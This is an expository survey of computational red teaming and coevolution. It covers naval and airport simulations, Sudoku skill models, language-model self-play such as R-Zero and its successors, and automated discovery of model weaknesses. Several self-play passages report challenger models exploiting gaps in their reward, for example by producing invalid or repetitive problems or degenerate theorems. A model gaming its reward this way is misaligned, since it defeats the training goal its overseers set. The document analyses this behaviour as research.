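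Some methods rely on the two sides' strategies eventually settling. Wong (2025), in *Strategic adversarial analysis of a game theory security model*, states this assumption and adjusts an attacker's and a defender's strategies on a computer network until both stop changing. The assumption would fail in the naval game, where the strategies would never settle.

Real opponents also adapt in turn. O'Reilly (2020) describes Mirai, a network of hijacked machines that attackers used to flood websites with traffic. It grew before an attack, shrank sharply as defenders repelled it, and then adapted and grew again. Biologists call such a contest a Red Queen race, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place. The race need not be a closed loop like the naval game, because a defender who patches a flaw usually keeps the patch. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi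 and colleagues (2026) set up such a race on purpose, using a language model to evolve programs that fight each other in a game called Core War. They argue that most such systems miss something by evolving towards a fixed goal.

#### Keeping past opponents

The usual remedy for cycles is an archive of past opponents, sometimes called a hall of fame. A new plan must be tested against the archived opponents as well as the latest one.

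Suppose blue also has a plan D, which scores 0.5 against each of A, B and C. If blue considers only red's latest plan, it will never choose D, because some other plan always scores 1, as B does against C and C does against A. Yet D is the only plan that beats all three. Averaged over A, B and C in the archive, blue's first three plans score 0 and D scores 0.5, so the search keeps D.

An archive can also be misleading if it fills up with copies of one opponent. With eight copies of A and one each of B and C, blue's plan C averages 0.7 and displaces D, although red can still beat it with B. The archive therefore needs to be varied as well as large. GAME, a recent algorithm from Manai, Legendre and colleagues, is designed to produce variety. It alternates between the two sides, evolving a diverse set of strong solutions for each, with fixed solutions from the other side as the tasks.

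### A frigate against seven attack craft

DSO, the Singaporean laboratory behind the Automated Red Teaming framework, also built a two-sided version called Automated Co-Evolution, or ACE. *Maritime Force Protection Study using MANA and Automatic Co-Evolution* (Lauren, Silwood and colleagues, 2009) tried it on a frigate escorting a lightly armed troop ship. Seven small craft attack, three of them suicide boats and four carrying rocket-propelled grenades. More than 30 neutral vessels are in the area, and blue, the defending side, can't tell that a craft is hostile until it comes within 500 metres.

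ACE could vary three blue settings: how far two scout boats spread out, how aggressive the frigate was, and how closely it stayed with the troop ship. It could also vary 14 red settings, which consisted of a starting position and a waypoint for each craft. In each of five rounds, blue evolved against red's current plan, and then red evolved against blue's new one. This took about 28,000 runs and 20 hours on a computer cluster.

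The researchers then created two variants of the scenario. In one, red attacked from the north and south at once. In the other, the frigate lost its main gun and close-range defence gun. The table shows how often red hit the troop ship.

| Round | Original, after blue adapts | Original, after red adapts | Two directions, after blue adapts | Two directions, after red adapts | Weaker frigate, after blue adapts | Weaker frigate, after red adapts |
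|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 95% | 10% | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 85% | 35% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 35% | 5% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 35% | 10% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 40% | 20% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

The zeros overstate blue's strength, because ACE had just tuned blue against that same attack. The damage red does after adapting to a blue plan is a better measure of the plan's quality. In the original scenario, this fell from 95% to between 35% and 40%. Lauren and colleagues call the outcome cyclic, but they also note that blue found a stable defence after the second round, and the figures support that. The drop is much too large to be chance variation between runs, even with only 20 runs per plan. It could still mean that red's later searches were unlucky, and a longer red search against blue's final plan would help check this.

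When red attacked from two directions, the pattern was closer to that of the naval game. Each time blue found an effective counter, red then defeated it almost completely. Red's four northern craft drew the frigate towards them, while the other three attacked the unprotected troop ship.

The weaker frigate lost almost every time, whatever blue tried. This could be the most useful of the three results for a planner because it suggests that blue needs better weapons, not just new tactics. But ACE could change only three things about blue, and the troop ship's escape route was not among them, so there might be an effective tactic that ACE couldn't try.

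In the better plans that blue evolved, the frigate followed the fleeing troop ship, where it had room to separate the attackers and deal with them one at a time. This surprised the researchers. Red responded by sending all its craft at once, or by attacking in waves until one got through.

### Strong plans and dangerous counters

A planner wants to keep the attacks that defeat a good plan, because they are as valuable as the plan itself, whereas someone who evolves a chess program can keep the champion and discard the opponents that trained it. Hingston and Preuss (2011), in *Red teaming with coevolution*, argue that red teaming differs enough from other uses of coevolution to benefit from specially designed algorithms. They point out that analysts want to understand the options open to each side in a conflict, so their algorithm evolves strong strategies and dangerous counter-strategies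 at the same time.

A counter that is dangerous to one plan may do poorly against most others. Suppose a patrol loses 10% of its boats to most raids but 70% to one night raid, which does little harm to any other patrol. A program that scores each raid by its average damage across all patrols will probably drop the night raid. A commander about to adopt this patrol needs a program that searches for the raid that would do this patrol the most damage, and so keeps the night raid.

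Hingston and Preuss tested the algorithm on two problems. It did well at solving an abstract problem with some features that make searching difficult. They report that it also gave useful insights into a practical red teaming scenario. The abstract result is easier to assess because such a problem can have a known solution, whereas the usefulness of an insight depends on the analyst. A simpler algorithm might also have produced the same insights. In similar earlier work with Daniel Spierling, *RedTNet* (2010), they represented strategy games as simple graphs and used red teaming to look for alternative strategies.

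### What robustness costs

In the naval game, plan D was the safest choice, but it scored only 0.5 where the right specialist would have scored 1. Decraene and colleagues describe the same trade-off in coevolutionary red teaming generally, where plans that evolve against many red tactics perform only averagely against them. A specialist will do better if the planner has good evidence about which attack is coming, but it could fail badly if the attacker can watch the defence and change plans.

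The trade-off makes it hard to compare the two kinds of search. In the simulated network described in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, performance reached higher peaks and held up longer when only one side evolved. But an opponent that stays the same is easier to beat, so this result doesn't show that one-sided training produces better defenders. A fairer test would put both kinds of defender against attackers that neither had faced.

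Some evidence favours training both sides. *Adversarial agent-learning for cybersecurity* compared several learning algorithms in simulated network attacks. One combined evolution strategies with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Relative to the others, it did best when attackers and defenders learned together, rather than against opponents that did not learn.

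*Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* (2024) proves that a simple coevolutionary algorithm gets close to the best solution of an artificial two-sided task, the Diagonal problem, in polynomial time on average. This means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The result holds if mutations are rare enough and each generation has enough offspring. The matching algorithm with one population fails to get close in polynomial time. Coevolution can therefore efficiently solve some problems that ordinary evolution can't, although the proof covers only a problem made for analysis.

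### Delays at Sydney Airport

In air traffic, red is usually a combination of events, such as a busy hour and a closed taxiway. In *Discovering Delay Patterns in Arrival Traffic with Dynamic Continuous Descent Approaches*, Alam, Zhao and colleagues looked for combinations that would delay aircraft on their way into Sydney's domestic terminal. The team came from the University of New South Wales and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, which helped fund the work.

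Airliners traditionally descend in steps, levelling off between them. In a continuous descent, the aircraft doesn't level off and keeps its engines near idle for most of the way, which reduces noise and emissions. The dynamic version calculates a separate route for each aircraft as it arrives. Studies of such procedures had generally covered only the airspace, so they could not show what happened when a landed aircraft's taxiway was blocked.

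Red had two populations, which evolved together:

- A traffic scenario was a set of 12 numbers that generated 100 flights. These set the average gap between arrivals (from 45 to 90 seconds), the direction the flights came from and how widely they were spread, the mix of light, medium and heavy aircraft, and the choice of runway.
- A ground scenario contained ten events, each starting within the first three hours and lasting up to two. An event could close one of 39 runways, taxiways and gates, or restrict it to aircraft of certain sizes. (The 39 include six runways because the model counts each direction separately.)

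Blue consisted of the descent procedure and the rules for handling disruption. Blue could slow an aircraft, hold it in the air for 60 seconds at a time or send it to another runway or gate, but these rules did not evolve.

The program first paired each traffic scenario with a random ground scenario and ran the pair in an air traffic simulator. It then tested each ground scenario with the best traffic scenario, and continued to alternate for 100 generations. Both populations had the same measure of fitness, the average delay between a point on the approach and the gate:

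Delay = (sum of actual arrival time − expected arrival time, over all flights) / 100

This is cooperative coevolution, because traffic and ground events score well together when they cause long delays. It doesn't produce the naval game's cycles of attack and reply. The method is closer to the one-sided searches of the earlier war games, since its two populations are both parts of red and blue's rules don't change.

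#### What the search found

The best traffic scenarios settled on a gap of 52 seconds between arrivals, give or take 6, with most flights coming from the south-east. Taxiway C was the worst bottleneck, affecting the most aircraft and causing the most delay. Taxiway G and runway 16R also ranked high. Complete closures did not dominate the search. In the example listed, the final ten events include one complete closure and four cases where only medium aircraft could use a runway, taxiway or gate.

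The south-east may be Sydney's weak side, but the search could not try an equally wide spread of flights from every direction. The program numbers the possible entry points around the airport from 0 to 103, and its formula lets flights spread out most when they centre on the middle of that range. Flights centred near either end must all arrive from almost the same place. The winning scenarios centred on about point 50, almost exactly the middle. Renumbering the points from a different start and running the search again would show whether the direction or the numbering explains the result.

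The totals for taxiway C have a similar weakness. Alam and colleagues added up delays over all 100 generations, and a search that selects for harmful events produces them more and more often. The totals therefore reflect both how much harm a blocked taxiway does and how often the program blocked it.

Two details of the conclusions also conflict with the results. The conclusions name runway 16L, while the charts and the list of final events point to 16R. They also describe the main problem as closure to medium aircraft, but that event leaves the runway or taxiway open only to medium aircraft. An airport would have to resolve both conflicts before changing anything.

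The study did not run the same scenarios with ordinary stepped descents. A blocked taxiway delays aircraft however they descended, so the results are stronger evidence of weak points at the airport than of a weakness in the new procedure.

### Letting the airspace adapt

Wenjing Zhao, one of the team, continued this work in a doctoral thesis, *On Dynamic Capacity-Demand Balance in the Terminal Area* (2012). The thesis is about the terminal area, the crowded airspace around an airport where aircraft line up to land and climb away after take-off. Zhao treats this airspace and the facilities on the ground as parts of one system, because a problem at a gate can hold up aircraft still in the air.

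Zhao first built a coevolutionary red teaming environment to evaluate new airspace concepts and find weaknesses in the whole system. As in the Sydney study, the challenge came from traffic and events on the ground. A later version could also redesign blue by generating airspace arrangements for particular scenarios. Flight paths in these arrangements could change with conditions, so that the airport would cope better with disruption on the ground.

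This version scored designs on efficiency and safety separately. The safety score included a measure of collision risk, which Zhao based on how aircraft performance varies from flight to flight. Two flights with safely separated routes may still come too close if one descends a little faster than planned. Efficiency and safety often conflict, since larger gaps between aircraft lower the risk but reduce the number that can land. As in the anchorage study, the result was a range of designs, and an analyst could choose among them according to how urgent it was to meet demand.

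Zhao automated part of the repair that the Sydney study left to people. But the designs suit particular scenarios, so an airport would have to recognise which scenario was developing and switch designs in time. Controllers would also need to work safely with the new design, which a score for efficiency and collision risk doesn't measure.

### A red team that runs beside the real system

Without an enemy, analysts need another way to decide what counts as a challenge. Abbass's book *Computational Red Teaming* approaches this by analyzing risk and challenge. Risk management commonly defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. By that definition, a closed taxiway is a risk because it threatens an airport's objectives, such as getting passengers to the gate on time.

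A useful challenge has to be hard enough to expose a limit but plausible enough for someone to act on. Closing all of Sydney's runways for the day would cause more delay than anything the search found, but nobody would learn from it. In the Sydney study, the researchers set the boundary of what was plausible by hand, allowing ten events of no more than two hours each.

Abbass's Shadow CRT Machine would challenge a system in this way during daily operations, and help the people in charge think through problems and design remedies. At an airport, it might take in the current traffic, simulate the next hour with different disruptions, and warn that the loss of one taxiway would leave 20 aircraft waiting. It could then look for a change that would prevent the queue. Unlike the searches in war games, its search would have to finish before the situation changed, and staff would learn to ignore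 the machine if it raised too many false alarms.

The Shadow CRT Machine is known mainly as a design, but a narrower system shows that part of the idea is workable. *Computational Red Teaming for Correction of Traffic Events*, by Amin, Tang and colleagues including Abbass, deals with experiments in which people handle simulated air traffic in real time. The researchers need certain events to happen, but the participants' decisions can prevent them. For instance, a planned conflict between two aircraft disappears if a controller has already sent one of them another way. The team used computational red teaming to correct the traffic so that the planned events would still occur.

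A red program of this kind has to track people's decisions and respond while they are still working, as the Shadow CRT Machine would. But the experiment used simulated traffic, and the corrections were made for the experiment's purposes rather than to help the controllers. To test the Shadow CRT Machine fully, researchers would have to run it beside a working control centre and compare the staff's decisions with and without its advice.

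## Finding a solver's weak skills and setting tasks to match: Sudoku and reasoning models

The red agents in the war games did well when blue did badly. A red agent can also work like a teacher, choosing tasks that will make blue more skilled. In *Computational Red Teaming in a Sudoku Solving Context*, Leu and Abbass (2018) split this job into skill assessment, where red estimates what blue can and cannot do, and task probing, where red searches for tasks to match.

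Red needs both parts because a task can be hard without being useful. A child who can add but hasn't learned to carry will fail at both 47 + 38 and calculus, but only the sum gives practice in carrying.

### Four skills, four small networks

A Sudoku player fills a grid of 81 cells with the digits 1 to 9 so that no digit appears twice in any unit, meaning a row, a column or one of the nine 3 × 3 boxes. Computers do this easily. One program that Leu and Abbass review turns the grid into a logical formula and finds the answer within milliseconds. But such a program is little help in assessing a person, because it doesn't rely on the skills people use and so can't have the same gaps in them.

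Leu and Abbass instead modelled how people play. A player works out the candidates for each empty cell, meaning the digits that the rules still allow there, and then looks for patterns that rule some of them out. The study covers four of these skills:

- A naked single is a cell with only one candidate left. The player writes it in and removes that digit from the other cells in the same row, column and box.
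- A hidden single is a digit that fits in only one cell of a unit, although that cell has other candidates too. The player removes the others.
- A naked double is a pair of cells in a unit that have the same two candidates and no others, such as 2 and 3. Those digits must go in those cells, so the player removes them from the rest of the unit.
- A hidden double is a pair of digits that fit in only the same two cells of a unit, although the cells have other candidates. The player removes the others from both cells.

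For each skill, the researchers trained a small neural network, a program that adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match a set of examples. The network processes one unit at a time. It has 81 inputs, one for each of the nine digits in each of the unit's nine cells. An input is 1 if the digit is still possible in that cell and 0 if it has been ruled out, so a cell with the candidates 2, 4, 7 and 9 becomes 010100101.

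The training examples were artificial. A single can occur in 81 ways, since any of nine digits can be in any of nine cells. A double can occur in 1,296 ways, since there are 36 pairs of digits and 36 pairs of cells. The researchers generated all of these patterns and added an equal number of random examples without the pattern.

The networks come in two versions, skill detection and skill localisation. A skill detection network has one output, which indicates whether the pattern is present somewhere in the unit. A skill localisation network has nine outputs, one for each cell, and must also show where the pattern is. Both versions hard-code the order in which the solver tries its skills and the removal of candidates. The networks only recognise patterns, and they cannot choose between several that appear at once.

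### What training changed

The researchers ran both versions on one puzzle and used degrees of freedom to measure how much of it remained unsolved. *On the role of working memory in trading-off skills and situation awareness* (Leu, Tang and Abbass, 2018) defines these as the total number of candidates left in the empty cells, so a finished grid has none. "Untrained" in the table means after a single pass through the training examples.

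| Version | Networks | Naked singles found | Naked doubles found | Hidden singles found | Hidden doubles found | Degrees of freedom left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Untrained | 2 | 0 | 17 | 1 | 153 |
| Detection | Trained | 54 | 5 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Localisation | Untrained | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 181 |
| Localisation | Trained | 31 | 3 | 19 | 1 | 73 |

With detection, training took the solver from 153 degrees of freedom to 0, so it finished the puzzle. With localisation, it went from 181 to 73 and got stuck. Leu and Abbass expected localisation to do worse because it is a harder task for the networks. Another reason may be that their published training procedure sets all nine outputs to 1 whenever the pattern is present, not just the outputs for the cells that contain it. If their code did the same, the networks could have learned whether a pattern was present but not where it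 was.

The pattern counts are an imperfect measure of each skill. Every cell a solver fills can create new naked singles, so a solver that gets stuck early has fewer to find. To assess a solver, red would need to know what share of the available patterns it found. All four solvers found exactly one hidden double, so the puzzle provides almost no information about their skill at finding them. To assess that skill, red would have to pick a different puzzle.

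Leu and Abbass model blue's skills and how blue acquires them, which is groundwork for skill assessment. They do not address task probing, and their study contains no such red agent.

In the companion study by Leu and colleagues, 19 simulated players worked through the same fixed series of puzzles over nine levels, from a grid with 76 cells already filled to one with 32. Each player had 54 units of working memory, divided between its skills for scanning the grid and the information it had gathered. Players with little room for skills began to fall behind at the fifth level, while those with little room for information held up better. Red therefore can't tell from a failed puzzle whether the player never learned a skill or lacks the free memory to use it.

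### The missing half: choosing the puzzle

Suppose a player's skill profile shows that they find nearly all the available naked singles, hidden singles and naked doubles, but only 10% of the hidden doubles. Red has a large collection of puzzles and a solver in which it can switch each of these four skills on or off. It could use the profile by running the solver on each puzzle twice, once with only the player's three reliable skills and once with all four.

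| Puzzle | Degrees of freedom left with three skills | Degrees of freedom left with all four | Red's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | Reject, because the player can already solve it |
| Q | 64 | 0 | Set it, because hidden doubles are all that the player lacks |
| R | 140 | 95 | Reject, because it also needs skills outside the four |

A red agent that scored points when blue failed, as in the war games, would choose R, whereas a teacher would choose Q. Red would set several puzzles like Q before updating the profile and looking for the next gap, because a player can solve a single puzzle by a lucky guess or fail it through a slip.

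### Language models that set problems for each other

Since 2025, researchers have built this missing half with language models. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) comes closest to the scheme that Leu and Abbass describe. A teacher model lists the skills needed for a set of maths problems and maps each skill to the problems that need it. The researchers find test problems that a student model does poorly on, and the teacher infers from the student's answers which skills are missing. The teacher then gives more weight to existing problems that need those skills, or writes new ones. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a related method that records the recurring causes of a solver's errors and writes new questions to target them.

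*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one language model, a challenger (red) that writes maths problems and a solver (blue) that answers them. The two take turns training, as in coevolution, without a list of skills or any problems or answers supplied by humans.

1. The challenger writes problems, and the solver, which stays fixed at this stage, answers each one ten times.
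2. The program treats the most common answer as correct and calculates p̂, the share of the ten answers that agree with it.
3. The challenger earns a reward based on p̂, minus a penalty if the problem resembles others in the same batch. Training makes problems that earn high rewards more likely.
4. The challenger writes 8,000 new problems, and the program keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree.
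5. The solver trains on these problems, earning 1 for the most common answer and 0 for any other. The cycle then returns to step 1.

Before the penalty, the challenger's reward is:

Reward = 1 − 2 × |p̂ − 1/2|

The vertical bars mean the distance between p̂ and one half, regardless of which is larger. The reward is 1 − 2 × 0 = 1, the maximum, when p̂ is 0.5, and 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 when p̂ is 0.9. If all ten answers to a problem agree, the reward is 0. The challenger therefore gets the highest reward for problems at the edge of the solver's ability, like puzzle Q. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes the same idea in software, where one role plants bugs for another to repair and gets the highest reward when about half the repairs succeed.

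The program has no answer key, so p̂ measures agreement among the solver's answers, although Huang and colleagues call it accuracy. If nine of the ten answers are the same wrong number, the reward is 0.2, the same as for an easy problem that the solver gets right nine times.

They justify the target of one half with a result from learning theory. It gives a minimum for how far the solver is from an optimal one:

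Distance ≥ p̂(1 − p̂) / 2β²

Here β is a fixed training setting. The product p̂(1 − p̂) is largest at 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.09 at 0.9. But this gives only a minimum for how much the solver can learn, so it could still learn a lot from a problem it almost always gets wrong. Also, the "optimal" solver in this set-up always gives the most common answer, even when that answer is wrong.

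### How much the solvers improved

Huang and colleagues tested three sizes of the Qwen3 model over four rounds. The scores below are averages over seven maths benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
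| 4 billion | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

The 4-billion-parameter model gained 6.49 points by the third round, mostly in the first, then lost 2.55 points in the fourth. The smaller models peaked sooner. An 8-billion-parameter model rose from 49.18 to 54.69 over three rounds.

Some of this improvement would have come without a trained challenger. According to the *R-Zero* project page, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.87 after training on problems from an untrained challenger and 53.39 after the first round with a trained one. So untargeted problems produced 2.69 points of the 4.21-point gain. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they produced only 1.78 of 5.48 points, so the trained challenger's targeting mattered more there.

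Huang and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on a set of maths problems with human-made labels. It scored 48.99, about the same as with R-Zero's self-made problems alone. Two rounds of R-Zero followed by the human-labelled set raised the score to 51.34.

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero on the 4-billion-parameter model for ten rounds. The model's score again peaked in the third round, at 49.10, but by the tenth it had fallen to 34.60, well below its starting score of 46.17. That starting score was higher than the 42.58 measured originally, so the gain at the peak was 2.93 points rather than 6.49. The starting scores differ most on the Minerva benchmark, where the two teams scored the untrained model at 38.24 and 51.84. An untrained model may be able to solve a problem but not present the answer in the form the test expects, so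 some of the original gain could reflect better presentation.

### Wrong answers and broken questions

As the challenger's problems become harder, the solver's most common answer, which serves as the label for training, is more often wrong, and training then rewards the solver for giving that wrong answer. Huang and colleagues checked samples of 200 problems using GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI. The share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A second check, using Google's Gemini, gave lower figures for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 71.0% in the first round to 42.2% in the fourth.

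They argue that wrong labels are not the main reason for the decline. The 0.6-billion model began to get worse when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion model kept improving until only 48.8% were. This rules out a single threshold of label accuracy for all models, but wrong labels could still be the main cause, because larger models may be less affected by them.

Using one model for both roles lowered the share of correct labels in the first round from 71.0% to 63.4%, and the score started falling after that round. Huang and colleagues suspect overconfidence, since the model that writes the problems shares the biases of the model that answers them. Wheeler's requirement that an independent party do the red teaming seems to apply here too, although even R-Zero's two separate models start as copies of each other.

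Some problems have no right answer because they leave out a condition or contradict themselves. Li and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, check 200 of R-Zero's problems from each round. The share that were valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Only 27.64% of the problems that the filter in step 4 kept in the fifth round were valid, although Huang and colleagues had expected it to remove bad problems. An invalid problem can split the solver's answers just as a hard but valid one does, so both the reward and the filter favour it.

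*Questioning the Questions* tests whether these invalid problems do any harm. The researchers trained one copy of the 4-billion-parameter model on 1,273 problems, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with the 507 repaired. The first scored 46.54, barely above the untrained model, and the second scored 49.91.

### Problems that only look different

R-Zero penalises problems whose wording resembles that of others in the same batch. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, give the example of two puzzles, one about chickens and rabbits and the other about cars and wheels, that share few words but need the same reasoning. Using GPT-4o as the judge, they found that the share of R-Zero's new problems that repeated earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%.

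*Questioning the Questions* reran R-Zero and found the same narrowing. The five most common types of problem grew from 17% of the sample in the first round to 69% in the fifth. As with the simulated raiders, the search exploited a gap in its scoring. A problem's penalty depends on the size of its group, and the wording-based comparison split the largest type into 22 groups, so the penalty did little to stop the narrowing. If 44 of 100 problems were of one type, each would lose 0.44 of its reward in a single group, but only 0.02 if they were split into 22 groups of two.

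R-Diverse makes two changes. It translates each problem into a short program that would solve it and compares the programs, so the chickens and the cars count as near-duplicates. It also stores problems from earlier rounds, like the archive of past opponents in coevolution, and penalises the challenger for returning to them. The 4-billion model's score rose in every round and reached 52.59 in the fifth, by which time R-Zero's had fallen to 42.9. It reached only 49.62 without the stored problems and 50.50 without the program comparison. The problems also stayed at the right difficulty. In each round, the solver that the challenger had trained against got between 47% and 50.5% of them right, judged against GPT-4o's answers.

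In *Questioning the Questions*, Li and colleagues propose R-Quest, which addresses both faults. It first teaches the solver to reject invalid problems, and the challenger loses reward when most of the solver's responses reject its problem. R-Quest also compares each new problem with eight others from the batch and gives the challenger no reward if any of them is the same type. If that type makes up a share p of the batch, the problem's chance of passing is about (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%.

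With R-Quest, the model was still improving in the tenth round, when it scored 51.92. Comparing each problem with sixteen others instead of eight made the problems more varied but lowered the scores, perhaps because it also discouraged harder versions of familiar types. The validity check mattered more in the long run, since performance collapsed in the later rounds without it. R-Quest is not fully self-taught, because GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the examples from which the solver learned to recognise invalid problems. *J-Zero* (2026) instead trains a judge alongside the challenger and the solver.

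### When a computer can check the answers

Some systems avoid wrong labels with an outside check. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both sets and solves coding tasks, and running the code shows whether an answer is right. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), Bailey, Wen and colleagues use Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Their solver tries to prove 3,323 theorems. For each one it hasn't proved, a challenger writes an easier, related theorem for practice.

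The challenger's reward is zero if the solver never proves the practice theorem, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed. One success in eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875, and four give 0.5, so this reward favours harder tasks than R-Zero's does. The program multiplies the reward by a score from a third model, the guide, which rates how relevant the theorem is and how clearly it is stated.

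Without the guide, the problems degenerated even though every accepted proof was correct. More than 80% of the practice theorems ended up with conclusions made of several statements joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original theorems. The practice theorems' conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the normal length. Correct proofs therefore don't prevent a challenger from drifting towards useless problems. The effect on the solver was modest, though. Bailey and colleagues project that it would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the guide and 65.5% without it, and they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution.

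Showing the challenger which theorem the solver had failed to prove mattered more. Without this information or the guide, the challenger still wrote many difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary training on the original theorems. Like puzzle R, those problems were hard but didn't target the skills the solver lacked. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) writes practice problems for a single target problem, even when nobody can check answers to the target.

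After 200 rounds, Bailey and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the theorems than a related 671-billion-parameter model proved in four attempts at each. The smaller model had a large advantage because it made eight attempts at every theorem in every round, and any theorem it ever proved was counted. The count also covers only theorems it had practised for, so it doesn't show how much better the solver became at proving new ones.

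## Challenging a source of knowledge to find and fill its gaps

In the Sudoku and maths studies, red set tasks to make blue a better solver. Red may instead challenge blue to obtain its knowledge. Blue is then a knowledge source, which can be an expert, a document collection or a model. A challenge can reveal what the source doesn't know and may also push the source to learn it.

### The elicitor and the expert

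Leu and Abbass develop this idea at the end of their review of knowledge acquisition, first published in 2016. They describe knowledge acquisition as an exchange between an elicitor, who wants the knowledge, and an expert, who has it. Most accounts divide the work into three stages. In elicitation, the elicitor gathers raw material, for instance by asking a pilot about a difficult landing. In analysis, the elicitor sorts this material and looks for the reasons behind the pilot's decisions. In representation, the elicitor puts the result into a form others can use, such as a training manual or computer model.

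The elicitor also needs some idea of what to record. Leu and Abbass call this the ontological construct, the set of concepts considered necessary and sufficient to describe the activity. It works much like a form with blank fields.

They sort the existing methods by who does the eliciting:

- A human elicitor watches or questions human experts. This can produce rich detail, but only from a few people.
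- A program can imitate a human elicitor by running automated interviews or questionnaires. It could reach every pilot in an airline, but it goes no deeper than a human interviewer would.
- An autonomous program questions nobody and instead mines records of the activity, such as flight data, for patterns.

With language models, such programs can now write questions to suit the context and interpret answers given in the expert's own words. *Data Therapist* (2025) uses one to interview human experts this way. A language model can also be the source of knowledge. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extracted 100 million facts from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for $14,000. As *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) explains, the program starts with one subject, asks the model for facts about it, and then asks about each new name in the answers.

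According to Leu and Abbass, all three kinds of method share a limit. They extract the source's existing knowledge but leave the source unchanged. GPTKB still has this limit. The exercise added nothing to GPT-4.1's knowledge, and a fact the model lacked would be either missing from the collection or wrong in it.

### Two proposals for changing the source

The review proposes two ways to overcome this limit. One is coevolutionary acquisition, in which the elicitor and the expert both learn as they interact. The expert's answers help the elicitor ask better questions, and those questions improve the expert's own understanding.

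In challenge-based acquisition, the available expert doesn't know enough, so the elicitor first pushes the expert to learn and then collects the better knowledge. The elicitor doesn't need to know the answer, only how to show that the expert's first answer is inadequate. Suppose an engineer asks a technician why a pump keeps failing in winter, and the technician guesses. The engineer points out that the guess doesn't explain two failures in March. The technician checks the maintenance records and returns with a better explanation, which the engineer writes down.

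Leu and Abbass compare elicitation methods on two properties. One is autonomy, or how actively the elicitor seeks missing knowledge. An automated interview with a fixed script has very little autonomy because it can't ask for clarification when an answer doesn't fit the form. It moves on and leaves a gap, whereas a human interviewer would ask again.

The other property is the freedom to renegotiate what to record. In their example, someone tries to learn how to diagnose heart conditions from a questionnaire that asks only for the patient's height and weight. Even perfect answers would leave out most of what a doctor needs. In an open interview, the patient might mention breathlessness, and the interviewer could start recording it.

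They expect a trade-off between the two properties and sketch it as three curves, with existing methods lowest, coevolution above them and challenge-based acquisition highest. A likely reason is that a program can search for missing entries by itself when the form is fixed, but someone has to judge which new fields are worth adding. *Data Therapist* fits this pattern, since it chooses its own questions but organises the answers under established headings.

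Leu and Abbass call this forecast speculation, and no experiment supports the order of the curves. One of the works they cite for the challenge-based approach is a study of delays at Sydney Airport. Blue's procedures never changed in that study, so it shows that a challenge can find weak points but not that a challenged expert learns. The red chatbot that questions a team about its model of a robot's task is closer to what they propose.

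### One model inventing tests for another

Researchers have made more progress on finding gaps, especially in language models, because a program can easily ask a model thousands of questions. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a "scientist" model that invents tasks for a "subject" model, which may be a copy of the scientist. The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new one as a short program with instructions and a scoring rule. It discards the task if it is too similar to an earlier one. Otherwise, the subject attempts the task several times, and the program records whether the subject consistently succeeds or fails.

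With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at a cost of about 10 cents each. GPT-4o failed some surprisingly basic tasks. In one, it had to reverse the order of the words in a sentence about a fox and a dog, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two but didn't replace "dog".

The method has no outside reference for the truth. Code can check tasks that have one correct answer, but GPT-4o itself judges the more open ones. Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed fairly well with human judgements, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 means that the scorer passes every right answer and no wrong ones. However, the judge was slightly too generous, and agreement fell on the tasks that people rated very difficult. This is a serious weakness in a search for gaps, because a judge with the same knowledge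 as the subject is most likely to miss errors on the hardest tasks.

The choice of scientist also affects what the search finds. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, it produced 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o. Many were more unusual, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists.

### Following errors through Wikipedia

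*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses Wikipedia as the reference. The collection has 28.8 million paragraphs, too many to test one by one. The paper's method, stochastic error ascent, is a simple form of skill assessment based on the idea that a model that gets one paragraph wrong will probably struggle with similar ones.

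1. The program picks 40 paragraphs from 13 broad categories.
2. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each paragraph and rephrases them, giving 25 per paragraph. The rephrasing guards against errors caused by an odd choice of words.
3. The target model answers without seeing the paragraph. If it gets more than half of the questions wrong, the program marks the paragraph as a source error.
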